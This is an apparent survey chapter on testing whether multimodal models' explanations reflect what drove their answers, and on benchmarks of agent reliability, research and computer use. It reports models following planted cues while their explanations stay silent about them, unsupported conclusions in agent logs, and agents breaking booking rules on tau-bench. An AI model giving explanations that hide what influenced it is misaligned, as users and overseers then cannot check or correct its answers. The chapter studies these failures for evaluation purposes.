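In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' answers depended on their reasoning by altering the reasoning and measuring whether accuracy changed. Checking the sentences in an explanation against the image cannot show this. They studied DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, open models that use a tool to enlarge part of the picture while they reason. The enlarged crop is added to the sequence, and the model continues from there.

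In one experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced each crop with a part of the picture that barely overlapped with it and left the text unchanged. In another, they used GPT-4o to insert small mistakes into the text and kept the crops the same. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on two benchmarks that require models to find small details in large pictures.

| Model | What changed | V* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
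|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | Text | −13.1 | −13.3 | −9.0 |
| DeepEyes | Crops | −1.1 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | Text | −8.2 | −4.5 | −3.2 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | Crops | −1.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Liu's retrained model | Text | −17.8 | −17.8 | −16.9 |
| Liu's retrained model | Crops | −3.7 | −0.6 | −1.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore visual evidence, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The original picture stayed in the sequence, so a model could ignore a crop and still use the picture. The text also stayed, and it may already have included what the model read from the original crop. If the model had written that a flag is blue, replacing the crop wouldn't remove that statement. The original crop may therefore have influenced the answer through the text that followed it.

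A second measurement gives better evidence that the crops are poor explanations. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the crops supported the model's answer and, separately, had it try to answer the question from the crops alone. On V* Bench, the crops supported 50% of DeepEyes's answers and 26% of Pixel-Reasoner's. GPT-4o could answer correctly from the crops alone in 59% of cases for DeepEyes and 41% for Pixel-Reasoner. On questions about the spatial relation between objects, the crops supported only 10% of DeepEyes's answers. A user who treated the crop as the model's evidence would often be looking at the wrong part of the picture.

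Liu and colleagues blame the training reward, which encourages models to use crops but not to choose the right ones. They retrained a model with a bonus that it received only if another model could answer correctly from its crops alone, and the bonus was larger for smaller crops. Without the incentive for small crops, the model learned to select huge regions, sometimes the whole picture. With that incentive, the crops supported 61% of answers on V* Bench and were sufficient in 76% of cases. Better scores on these measures did not consistently come with higher accuracy.

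### Planting a misleading cue

A researcher who plants a false hint knows one thing that may have influenced the model's answer, and can check whether the model's explanation mentions it. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, November 2026) used this design to test whether models that mention such hints more often also resist them better.

In one scene, Qwen2.5-VL-7B has to name the colour of a purple eight-sided polygon, and it answers correctly. The researchers then suggest the wrong answer, "red", with marks on the image, a text hint, or both, and leave the polygon unchanged. A model follows the cue if it chooses the suggested answer, and resists if it chooses anything else. It acknowledges the cue if its chain of thought refers to the marks or the hint, but repeating the answer "red" doesn't count. A judge model labelled the acknowledgements, and on a sample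 it agreed with the final human labels in 112 of 113 judgements.

The main comparison uses 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without cues. Each cell shows the number of scenes when only the misleading marks were present, followed by the number when the text hint was added.

| | Cue acknowledged | Cue not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Cue followed | 4 → 43 | 40 → 6 |
| Cue resisted | 3 → 0 | 3 → 1 |

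With the text hint, the number of errors rose from 44 to 49, or from 88% to 98%. Silent errors, in which the model followed a cue without mentioning any, fell from 40 to 6, or from 80% to 12%. These two rates are linked:

silent error rate = error rate × share of errors that mention no cue

The silent error rate is 0.88 × 40/44 = 0.80 with marks only and 0.98 × 6/49 = 0.12 with both cues. This rate can fall because the model makes fewer errors or because it mentions the cue in more of them. Here the overall error rate rose from 0.88 to 0.98, so the whole fall came from the model mentioning the cue more often. A developer who reported only silent errors could claim an 85% reduction even though the model had become slightly easier to mislead.

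The rise in errors amounts to five scenes. Its 95% interval runs from 2 to 18 percentage points, but includes zero once Rahimiakbar and colleagues correct for all 24 of their comparisons. The rise in acknowledgement of the cue, from 14% to 86% of responses, is far too large to be chance. A cautious reading is that acknowledgement increased with no sign of better resistance. The experiment does not show that mentioning a cue makes a model follow it, because the text hint also made the cue stronger and easier to mention.

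An explanation that mentions one cue can omit another important one. The model made 49 errors when both cues were present. Of its explanations for these errors, 35 mentioned only the text hint, three only the marks, five both and six neither. Only eight explanations therefore mentioned the marks, although the marks had misled the model in 44 scenes when they were the only cue.

The marks had about as much influence when they were right. Of all 100 scenes, the model answered 50 correctly without marks, 4 with misleading marks and 91 with marks that indicated the correct option. A benchmark whose pictures happened to contain helpful marks would make the model's vision look much better than it is.

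On polygons, Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B also made more errors overall but fewer silent ones with the text hint added, while both counts rose for Gemma3-4B. On recoloured photographs, errors and silent errors rose in all four open models. Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tested three commercial models with both cues. These models had the three lowest scores in Humanity's First Exam, so their companies' leading models may well do better.

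| Model and task | Followed, acknowledged | Followed, silent | Resisted, acknowledged | Resisted, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, photographs | 2 | 0 | 38 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, two-option comparisons | 15 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, polygons | 13 | 2 | 15 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna, photographs | 0 | 0 | 4 | 44 |
| GPT-6 Luna, two-option comparisons | 0 | 19 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna, polygons | 6 | 6 | 4 | 18 |
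| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, polygons | 20 | 0 | 17 | 5 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 acknowledged a cue at similar rates on the photographs (82% of responses) and on the two-option comparisons of art style or visual similarity (71%), but it followed the misleading cue in 4% of the photographs and 90% of the comparisons. On the photographs, GPT-6 Luna, by contrast, rarely mentioned the cues, and it never followed them.

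Asking models to disclose cues doesn't reliably reduce their errors. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was prompted to give its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues, its silent errors on 40 polygon scenes fell from six to none, but it still got 39 of the 40 wrong. On 65 photographs, errors rose from 83% to 95%. Across 12 pairs of models and tasks, the prompt increased errors in seven, reduced them in three and made no difference in two.

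Disclosure is still useful when somebody reads it. A doctor who sees that the diagnosis relies on a note in the referral can check the note, so 43 acknowledged errors may do less harm than 40 silent ones. The acknowledgement makes no difference when software books appointments from the answer alone, and in that case 49 errors are worse than 44. An evaluator who publishes all four cells provides the figures needed to judge both uses.

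Rahimiakbar and colleagues also ran a control that complicates experiments on edited reasoning. They took 50 photographs with misleading cues and gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B different texts to continue from. The model scored 6% with its own misled reasoning and 60% with reasoning it had written before the cues were added. It scored 76% when given only the answer, and 2% when given the earlier reasoning with the answer removed. The text may therefore have worked mainly by naming an option, and the mistakes that GPT-4o inserted for Liu and colleagues could have worked in the same way. However, the reasoning left after removing the answer was mostly generic strategy, so the control does not show that specific visual reasoning is useless.

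### What probes find inside a model

If an explanation omits an influence, the model's internal vectors may still contain a trace of it. Researchers often look for such traces with a linear probe. They collect the vector h that one layer of the model computes for each of many responses, label each response 1 or 0 for some property, and fit the weights w and the constant b in

P(label = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

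The probe then labels responses that were not in its training data. If it does better than chance, the vectors contain information about the property that a simple weighted sum can extract.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of mirages in responses to images that were provided. Nobody can directly observe whether a model ignored an image, so they compared its replies with and without it. They labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage" if the reply without the image said that the image was missing. The labels are rough, since a model may infer an answer from the question and also confirm it in the image.

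To keep the probe from learning which topics produce mirages, they had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. They trained the probe on pairs of differently labeled responses to the same image and nearly the same question. As a check, they trained a simple classifier on the words of the responses. The table shows accuracy in percent, with chance at 50.

| Model | Method | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
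|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | Linear probe | 75.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| Ovis2.5-2B | Words only | 61.9 | 57.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Linear probe | 72.0 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Words only | 59.1 | 54.8 | 45.5 |

On VQA-RAD the probe clearly detects information that isn't apparent from the words, but it would still mislabel at least a quarter of responses. On the other benchmarks its advantage is sometimes tiny. A different probe reached 96% to 97% on VQA-RAD by using the difference between the vectors with and without the image, but it may largely have recovered the labelling rule. The labels came from comparing the two replies, and a reply about a missing image probably leaves an obvious trace in the vectors.

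Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from the text alone, or it may form something like a false image internally and answer from that. Their evidence includes a measure of how much the question helps:

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. With natural logarithms, a typical MMMU-Pro question makes the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely, and a typical VQA-RAD question makes it about a third less likely. Mirages on VQA-RAD therefore seem to come from something other than helpful wording. If the hypothesis is right, removing giveaway text from benchmarks would leave many mirages in place. But unhelpful wording doesn't prove that the model imagined a picture, and Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

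To find out whether a signal matters, researchers have to change it. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, did so in three models that accept both sound and images. They gave each model the same question with its evidence as audio and as a picture. One probe identified three directions in the internal vectors that encode the model's chosen answer. Another identified two directions that help predict whether the audio and the picture will lead to different answers. Cho and Park then shifted the vectors along each set of directions:

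h′ = h + αd

Here d is the direction of the shift and α is its size. The largest shifts along the answer directions changed 83% to 100% of answers. Shifts along the directions that predict disagreement changed almost no answers, no more than shifts in random directions did. When Cho and Park shifted the answer directions for only one medium, the two answers then differed on 77% to 100% of the questions where they had agreed.

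Within the normal range of variation, shifting the vectors along the directions that predict disagreement did not produce it. These directions may instead reflect something that accompanies disagreement, such as the difficulty of the question. Cho and Park scaled each shift to the natural spread of the vectors along its own directions, which made the shifts along the answer directions longer, about nine times as long in one case. A much larger shift along the directions that predict disagreement might still have an effect.

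Such a signal can still serve as a warning if it keeps working in new conditions. Uppaal and colleagues trained probes on the first two steps of each chain to detect false perception sentences. On later steps, the probes' AUROC, the chance that they score a randomly chosen false sentence above a randomly chosen true one, fell by about ten points.

### Crediting an answer to text or image

Attribution methods hide parts of the input and measure the effect on the answer. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does this for the image, the text and both together. Let D be the resulting fall in the log-probability of the model's answer. The image's credit is the average of two effects, that of hiding the image while the text is intact and that of hiding it when the text is already hidden:

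φ_image = ½[D_image + (D_both − D_text)]

φ_text = ½[D_text + (D_both − D_image)]

These are Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose that hiding the image lowers the log-probability by 1, hiding the text lowers it by 4 and hiding both lowers it by 6. The image then gets 1.5 of the credit and the text gets 4.5, so the image accounts for 25% of the total.

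The same idea works at a finer scale. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) describes MM-SHAP as assigning credit to individual words and image patches. PixelSHAP, from *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025), hides whole objects and measures how much the wording of the reply changes. It needs no access to the model's internals, so outsiders can apply it to commercial models.

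Agarwal, in *Towards Trustworthy Multimodal AI Systems*, argues that heatmaps and token attributions are insufficient for multimodal models, and calls for methods that reveal how the media interact. In the example above, the separate effects add up to 5 while the joint effect is 6, so one unit comes from the combination of text and image. Shapley values split that unit equally between text and image, so the final percentages don't show that there was any interaction.

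A large credit for text isn't a fault in itself, because every answer should depend on the question. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, therefore measure the direction of each input's influence. They first record the probabilities that a model gives to the options when it has only the text. They then estimate how far each piece of the question and image moves the full answer towards or away from those probabilities. Their score for language prior bias is

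LPB = φ̄_text − [ln(1 + e^(−φ̄_image)) − ln 2]

The bars over φ̄_text and φ̄_image mark averages over the pieces of each medium. If φ̄_text is positive, the question moves the model towards its text-only answer, and if φ̄_image is negative, the image moves the model away from that answer and lowers the score.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues applied the score to nine models on a benchmark designed to expose language priors. Answers were correct in 96% of the lowest-scoring tenth of responses and 15% of the highest-scoring tenth. The score's AUROC for detecting errors that followed the prior was 0.835. Adding the score as a training penalty raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points across eight models, which suggests that it measures more than a symptom of the errors.

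The strong link with errors depends on the choice of pictures. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues illustrate the bias with bananas that are visibly not yellow, where a model that answers "yellow" by default is wrong. The same answer would be correct for most ordinary photographs of bananas. A clinic could use such a score to find diagnoses that the scan had little influence on, but it would still have to check whether they were wrong.

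### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had to decide whether a model's answer was correct without seeing the image, as many blind users must. In one example, a model answers that a photograph taken in the afternoon was taken at noon, citing a clock on a building and shadows from a high sun. The explanation omits the time on the clock, and the shadows do not support an answer of noon.

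He and colleagues supplement such explanations with two scores. For visual fidelity, GPT-4o turns the explanation's claims into yes-or-no questions and answers them from the image. The score is the share of claims it confirms, which is 0.50 for the photograph. Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation rules out the other options. After masking any mention of the options, a language model estimates how strongly the explanation supports each one:

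contrastiveness = (support for the chosen answer)/(total support for all options)

The explanation supports "noon" at 0.98 but also "afternoon" at 0.72, so this score is only 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, a warning that the reader could not get from the fluent text.

When participants saw this product alongside the explanation, they judged the model's answers correctly 11.1 percentage points more often and believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often. Much of the benefit presumably came from GPT-4o examining the image. Showing participants GPT-4o's own answer to the original question might have helped as much, and would be a fair baseline in a future trial.

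The scores were least informative on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. On average, the product was 0.30 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones on A-OKVQA, a general test of visual reasoning, but only 0.13 higher on MMMU-Pro and 0.06 higher on VizWiz. For GPT-4o's answers on VizWiz, the difference was −0.08, so wrong answers scored slightly higher than correct ones. A method that works in a user study may therefore help much less with the questions its intended users ask.

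### What a measure of interpretability would need to capture

A clinic scoring explanations of X-ray readings would need radiologists to check the cited findings against the scan. They should focus on findings relevant to the diagnosis and record any decisive ones that the explanation leaves out. This would show whether the explanation is true and complete, but not whether the model used it to reach its reading.

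To test use, an evaluator could edit the scan. One version would remove every finding that the explanation cites, and another would alter an equally conspicuous feature that it doesn't cite. Then

dependence = P(answer changes | cited findings removed) − P(answer changes | uncited feature altered)

Suppose removing the cited findings changes 70% of diagnoses. If altering something else changes 60%, dependence is 10 points and the model is just sensitive to edits. If altering something else changes only 5%, dependence is 65 points and the explanation has identified findings that affect the diagnosis. The test is imperfect because an edited scan may look unnatural, and a diagnosis may rest on several findings, only some of which the explanation mentions. The evaluator should therefore also plant misleading cues in the scan and the referral, and report the four cells separately for each medium.

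Agarwal would score an explanation's faithfulness separately from whether people make better decisions with it. Testing the decisions in the clinic means giving some radiologists the model's answers with explanations and others the answers alone, then counting how many wrong answers each group accepts and how many right ones it rejects. Radiologists can see the images, unlike the participants in the study by He and colleagues, so an explanation may add less for them, or may draw their attention to a finding they would otherwise have missed.

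## Trials of agents that research, write and act

An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code, writing a report or changing a booking. Its user often sees only the result, and an explanation can prevent harm only if somebody reads it before the answer takes effect. Testing an agent on a set of questions with an answer key misses much of what matters about it.

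### What changes when nobody checks each step

Many tasks that people give agents have no single right answer. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) contrasts searching for one fact, which an evaluator can score against an answer key, with writing a long report, which has no key. Two good reports on the same question may use different sources and emphasise different findings.

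A coding assistant that succeeds on 90% of tasks can be useful when a programmer reads its code before running it and catches some of the mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the same success rate may be unacceptable in an agent whose output is the final action. They would therefore set stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous systems.

Errors also compound. Suppose that an agent needs 20 steps to finish a task, gets each step right 98% of the time, and fails the task if any step is wrong. If the steps are independent, its chance of finishing correctly is

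0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

An agent that is 98% accurate per step fails about a third of its 20-step tasks. If a check after each step corrects four errors in five, the error rate per step drops from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of success rises to 0.996²⁰, or about 92%. Zhang and colleagues build such checks into their system because, they argue, early mistakes in a research pipeline otherwise accumulate into unreliable text and badly matched images.

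Errors in real steps are rarely independent, and the effect depends on how the steps are arranged. In a chain where every step must succeed, errors that cluster in the same tasks spoil fewer tasks overall, so the true success rate is above 67%. When a second agent checks the first, however, shared errors make the check less effective. If the first agent errs on 10% of tasks and the checker misses 10% of those errors, only 1% of tasks should end in an undetected error. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and a checker that shares all the first agent's blind spots would let the full 10% through.

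Pan and colleagues also want evaluators to judge how an agent reached its result as well as the result itself. They count a correct conclusion from unsound reasoning as a failure, and they count it as a success when an agent notices that its evidence is incomplete and hands the case to a person, whereas scoring against an answer key would reverse both judgments.

### Research reports that depend on images

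A deep research agent searches for sources over many rounds and combines them into a report with citations. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 systems on 140 tasks that each combine a question with one or more images. Forty are everyday tasks with screenshots or photographs, and the other 100 use the charts, tables and diagrams found in research. The systems include dedicated research agents, models with web search, models without it, and four language models that received no images.

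The score has four parts, which the benchmark groups into three modules:

overall = 0.2 × report quality + 0.3 × citations + 0.2 × visual check + 0.3 × report images

To assess report quality, a judge model rates readability, insight, coherence and structure, and the evaluator combines these ratings with formula scores based on features such as headings and long sentences. A mismatch between upper- and lower-case labels in the code sets the formula's part of the structure score to zero for every report. To assess citations, the evaluator splits the report into claims and fetches the page cited for each one, and the judge model checks whether the page supports the claim. The evaluator also checks how many key claims have support, whether the report distorts its sources, and how varied those sources are.

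The report-images part covers pictures the system put into its own report. For a chart, 90% of the score depends on whether the report's reading of the data is correct. For a photograph, half depends on whether the picture matches the text in general and half on whether it supports the specific statement. A report with no scorable pictures gets zero for this part.

For the visual check, each task's author wrote down the facts that anyone could observe in the task's images, such as names, numbers and trends. The judge compares the report with this description, without seeing the images, and gives a mark from 0 to 10. A mark of 6 or more passes and scores 100, and anything lower scores zero. Under the judge's instructions, a report fails if it misidentifies any person or object, but it can omit details. In one task, Qwen3-VL was given three images about Japan: a population table, an unemployment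 graph and a graph of assets and output. Its report attributed each image's content to another of the three, and the judge gave it 1 out of 10.

The visual check counts for a fifth of the overall score, so a report that misidentifies the central image can still score 80. The table shows how far the visual and overall scores can differ. Citation coverage is roughly the percentage of key claims that the cited pages support.

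| System | Received images | Web search | Overall score | Passed visual check (%) | Citation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | 50.6 | 35.0 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | Yes | 44.7 | 46.4 | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | No | 43.7 | 19.3 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | No | 40.8 | 52.5 | 6.8 |
| Kimi K2 | No | No | 36.9 | 17.1 | 24.6 |
| Qwen 3 235B | No | No | 36.0 | 17.1 | 45.7 |
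| Qwen 3 VL 235B | Yes | No | 35.1 | 43.6 | 15.3 |
| o3-mini | No | No | 32.0 | 13.6 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | 28.6 | 10.0 | 4.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score but passed the visual check on only 35% of tasks. GPT-5.4 did best on that check, at 52%, but came seventh overall. The 17-point gap on the check lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score by about 3.5 points relative to GPT-5.4, so it must have gained about 13 points on the other parts. Its citation scores are also low, which suggests that the pictures in its reports made much of the difference. This arithmetic is approximate because Huang and colleagues have not fully reconciled the published table with their records of individual runs.

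The four systems that received no images passed the visual check on 14% to 19% of tasks, which serves as a blind baseline. The wording of a question may reveal what its image contains, and a system that writes little about the image has few chances to misidentify anything. GPT-4o received the images but passed on only 10% of tasks.

DeepSeek-V3.2 came sixth of 28 overall, despite having no access to the images or the web. Qwen 3 235B scored slightly higher overall than Qwen 3 VL, which had the images and passed the visual check more than twice as often. The overall ranking would mislead a buyer who needs an agent to read scans or charts.

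Huang and colleagues also compared an agent, Gemini Deep Research, with its underlying model, Gemini 3 Pro. The agent scored higher (49.4 against 44.7) and supported more of its claims with citations, but a larger share of its failed reports attached evidence to the wrong person or thing. All of these systems date from April 2026 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well today's leading models perform.

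### How far to trust the judge

An automated judge replaces the answer key here, so the scores can only be as reliable as the judge. Huang and colleagues had twelve annotators compare pairs of reports, with three voting on each pair. The full evaluator agreed with the majority in 73.5% of cases, compared with 61.2% for a judge with a simple prompt. The annotators agreed with one another 69.8% of the time. The evaluator's higher figure doesn't show that it judges better than a person, because it was compared with the majority vote of three people, which is more stable than one person's opinion. Without the visual check, the evaluator's agreement with the majority fell to 68.0%, which suggests that people care about misread images.

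This study took place within the author group, and the individual votes no longer exist. In a small blinded pilot, two outside raters compared 20 pairs, with ties allowed, and agreed with each other on 13. The evaluator matched the final human verdicts 40% of the time, while guessing among the three possible verdicts would match about a third. Twenty pairs are too few to be conclusive, but the pilot supports the evaluator less than the main study does.

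The visual check is among the least repeatable parts of the evaluation. When the judge scored the same Gemini 3.1 Pro reports five times, pairs of verdicts on the same report agreed 73.3% of the time. At a pass rate of 35%, they would agree about 55% of the time by chance. A single pass or fail is weak evidence about one report, so averages over 140 tasks are steadier.

Changing the judge also moved parts of the score in opposite directions. On one set of reports, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5.2 lowered the visual check from 38.6 to 26.4 and raised the citation score from 28.4 to 39.9. Huang and colleagues report that the total barely changed, from 36.8 to 37.1, but applying the stated weights to the published averages gives 37.4 and 35.3. Either way, the total does not show how seriously the judges disagreed about how often the reports misread an image.

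### Auditing how the agent worked

*MiroEval* (2026), from the AI company MiroMind, evaluates the research process as well as the report. Of its 100 tasks, 70 are text-only and 30 come with attachments such as images, PDFs and spreadsheets. Thirteen systems attempted the text-only tasks, and ten of them also attempted the rest.

The audit divides a system's log into steps such as searching, inspecting evidence and revising a plan. A judge model then scores five qualities: the breadth of the search, the depth of the analysis, whether conclusions improve as evidence arrives, how critically the system treats its sources, and how efficiently it works. The other half of the process score is based on comparing the log with the report: whether the main findings in the log reach the report, whether the log supports the report's main conclusions, and whether the system noticed and resolved contradictions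 between sources.

Systems scored much higher on the first of these comparisons than on the second. On tasks with attachments, MiroMind's own MiroThinker-H1 scored 86.6 for carrying findings into the report but 63.4 for conclusions that an auditor could trace back. OpenAI Deep Research scored 77.2 and 56.2. All ten systems had a gap of at least 20 points, and the gap was just as wide on the text-only tasks. *MiroEval* cannot distinguish untraceable conclusions that came from unlogged reasoning from those that were invented. In both cases, a reader can't check what the conclusion is based on, which is the problem of unfaithful explanations on a larger scale.

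The systems differed more in how they handled contradictions, with scores on tasks with attachments ranging from 56.3 for Qwen-3.5-Plus to 86.9 for MiroThinker-H1. A separate fact check labels each claim as right, wrong, unknown, or in conflict, which means that the web and the user's attachment disagree. For OpenAI Deep Research, 36 of about 1,350 claims were in conflict. The label doesn't indicate which source is correct, so it can't show whether the agent chose the right one.

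Across the 13 systems, process scores on the text-only tasks had a correlation of 0.88 with the combined scores for writing and factual accuracy. The audit therefore seems almost redundant for ranking systems, although OpenAI models judged both, and a shared preference for certain styles could raise the correlation. The combined score also obscures differences that matter to users. Kimi-K2.5 and Manus-1.6-Max both had process scores of 64.2, but Kimi scored 20 points higher on writing and seven points lower on factual accuracy.

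In *MiroEval*'s results, only five of the ten systems lost 3 points or more when tasks included attachments, although the paper states that most systems lose 3 to 10. The largest loss was 8.6 points, and Grok gained slightly. Factual accuracy hardly changed on average. The systems were given different tasks with and without attachments, so the attachments may not have caused even these differences.

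MiroMind based the benchmark partly on how people use its own product, which could have helped its system come first. However, five human annotators who ranked ten systems on a sample of five tasks agreed on the top three.

### Experts judge open-ended research

The most demanding trial of knowledge synthesis comes from machine-learning research and does not test vision. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished conference papers. The agents couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training. The researchers who wrote the original papers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agents wrote.

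This arrangement avoids two weaknesses of ordinary peer review. A developer can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that a conference accepts. Reviewers also often disagree. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

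Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, time on graphics processors and full web access. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The reviewers criticised hand-picked or artificial data, conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and dense writing. They also said the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early ideas.

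The agents completed all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the crashes to a missing directory. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors like this. A crash produces an error message, so the agent can correct the problem before it affects later steps, whereas a poorly chosen dataset weakens everything built on it without producing any message.

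Kirgis and colleagues say the agents failed because they had poor judgement about what makes research good enough, responded uncreatively to problems, did not abandon dead ends, used time and money poorly, and tended to forget instructions. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents had spent less than half of their model budget when they finished.

Each agent could send its draft to an AI reviewer, but the feedback did not make either paper good. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. The reviewer's record doesn't prove that it can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

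Two papers are a very small sample, and the experts knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own methods. However, Kirgis and colleagues saw most of the same failures when they repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. One difference was that this agent used up its whole budget in just over two days. Developers have released stronger models since, so the result describes agents of mid-2026. It shows that agents can succeed at tasks with a clear test of correctness and still fail at tasks where they must decide for themselves whether the evidence is sufficient.

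### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability directly, on two benchmarks that are not designed to test vision. They used the 165 tasks in GAIA's validation set, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Fifteen models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded instructions, altered data formats and made tools fail one time in five.

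| Dimension | What the twelve metrics cover | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Success or failure, types of action, order of actions, cost and time | Low consistency of outcomes in all models; costs vary widely, especially on GAIA |
| Robustness | Faulty tools, changed formats, reworded instructions | Most models handle faults and new formats well; rewording still affects many, with modest recent gains |
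| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Calibration has improved noticeably; discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | Obedience to rules, severity of violations | Recent leading models break far fewer rules; most violations are mild or moderate |

Discrimination is the chance that an agent reports higher confidence in a task it completed than in one it failed. On GAIA, some of the newest models had worse discrimination than older ones. A model can be well calibrated and still have poor discrimination, like the earlier example of a model that reported 90% confidence in every answer.

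Each robustness metric divides accuracy under changed conditions by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests scores 0.9, as does one that falls from 40% to 36%. For safety, Rabanser and colleagues use

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations)

If an agent breaks a rule in 4% of tasks and the average severity of those violations is 0.5, its safety score is 0.98. The overall reliability score excludes safety and is an equal average of the other three dimensions. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench.

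Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Accuracy improved much more, but part of this contrast follows from how the measures are defined. Customers would notice a large improvement if an agent that used to fail a task every time now completed it every time, but its outcome consistency would not change, because it was perfectly consistent before. The definition may also help to explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, since a weak model can score well by failing the same hard tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that larger models have more ways to approach a task.

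Faulty tests can also distort these measures. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and is rightly confident looks overconfident. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the trial used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks improved predictability and safety scores for nearly all agents.

### Whether greater capability would be enough

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that reliability measures are redundant because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. A model that always succeeds is consistent by definition, and complete confidence in each of its answers is justified.

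Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. Short of that, two agents with the same accuracy can still differ in how predictably they fail, like Models A and B in the earlier example. An agent may also do well on a benchmark but much worse when users phrase their requests differently. They expect agents to remain short of perfect accuracy because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

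That last point is the weakest part of the reply, because a clinic's appointment system doesn't become harder to operate when researchers write a harder test. For a fixed task, accuracy may well rise until few failures of any kind remain, and consistency then follows from the bound given earlier. On the elementary tasks of Kelly and colleagues, ranking models by accuracy also gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by the stricter family measure.

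Autonomy also strengthens the reply because an agent acting on its own has to get more things right. If an agent handles 200 bookings a day with 99.9% accuracy and its errors are independent, it will complete only 82% of days without a mistake. A clinic that wants to know whether those mistakes will be harmless, and whether the agent will flag them, also has to measure how severe the errors are and how well the agent can tell its wrong bookings from its right ones.

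### Operating a computer through its screen

In computer-use benchmarks, an agent looks at a screen, decides where to click or what to type, and continues until it considers the task finished. The best-known is XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, which runs real desktop software. A program then checks the state of the computer, for instance whether a file contains the right figures. In July 2025 XLANG Lab released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, after dealing with more than 300 problems in the original, including ambiguous instructions and websites that had changed.

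Scores on the corrected version are now high. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, ranked an agent from Intelligence-Indeed first in August, at 90.2%. Claude Fable 5, working from the screen alone, completed 86.0% of the tasks. In October, Steel.dev's tracker listed Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max at 86.1%.

These sources give only partial information about repeated runs. The official table has columns for the number of runs and the standard deviation, but none for the share of tasks an agent completes every time. Claude Fable 5's entry shows a standard deviation of 0.0, but this comes from a single run and so doesn't measure consistency. Anthropic's figure for Claude Mythos Preview is an average over five runs, according to Steel.dev. Averaging makes the score more precise but can't distinguish an agent like Model A from one like Model B.

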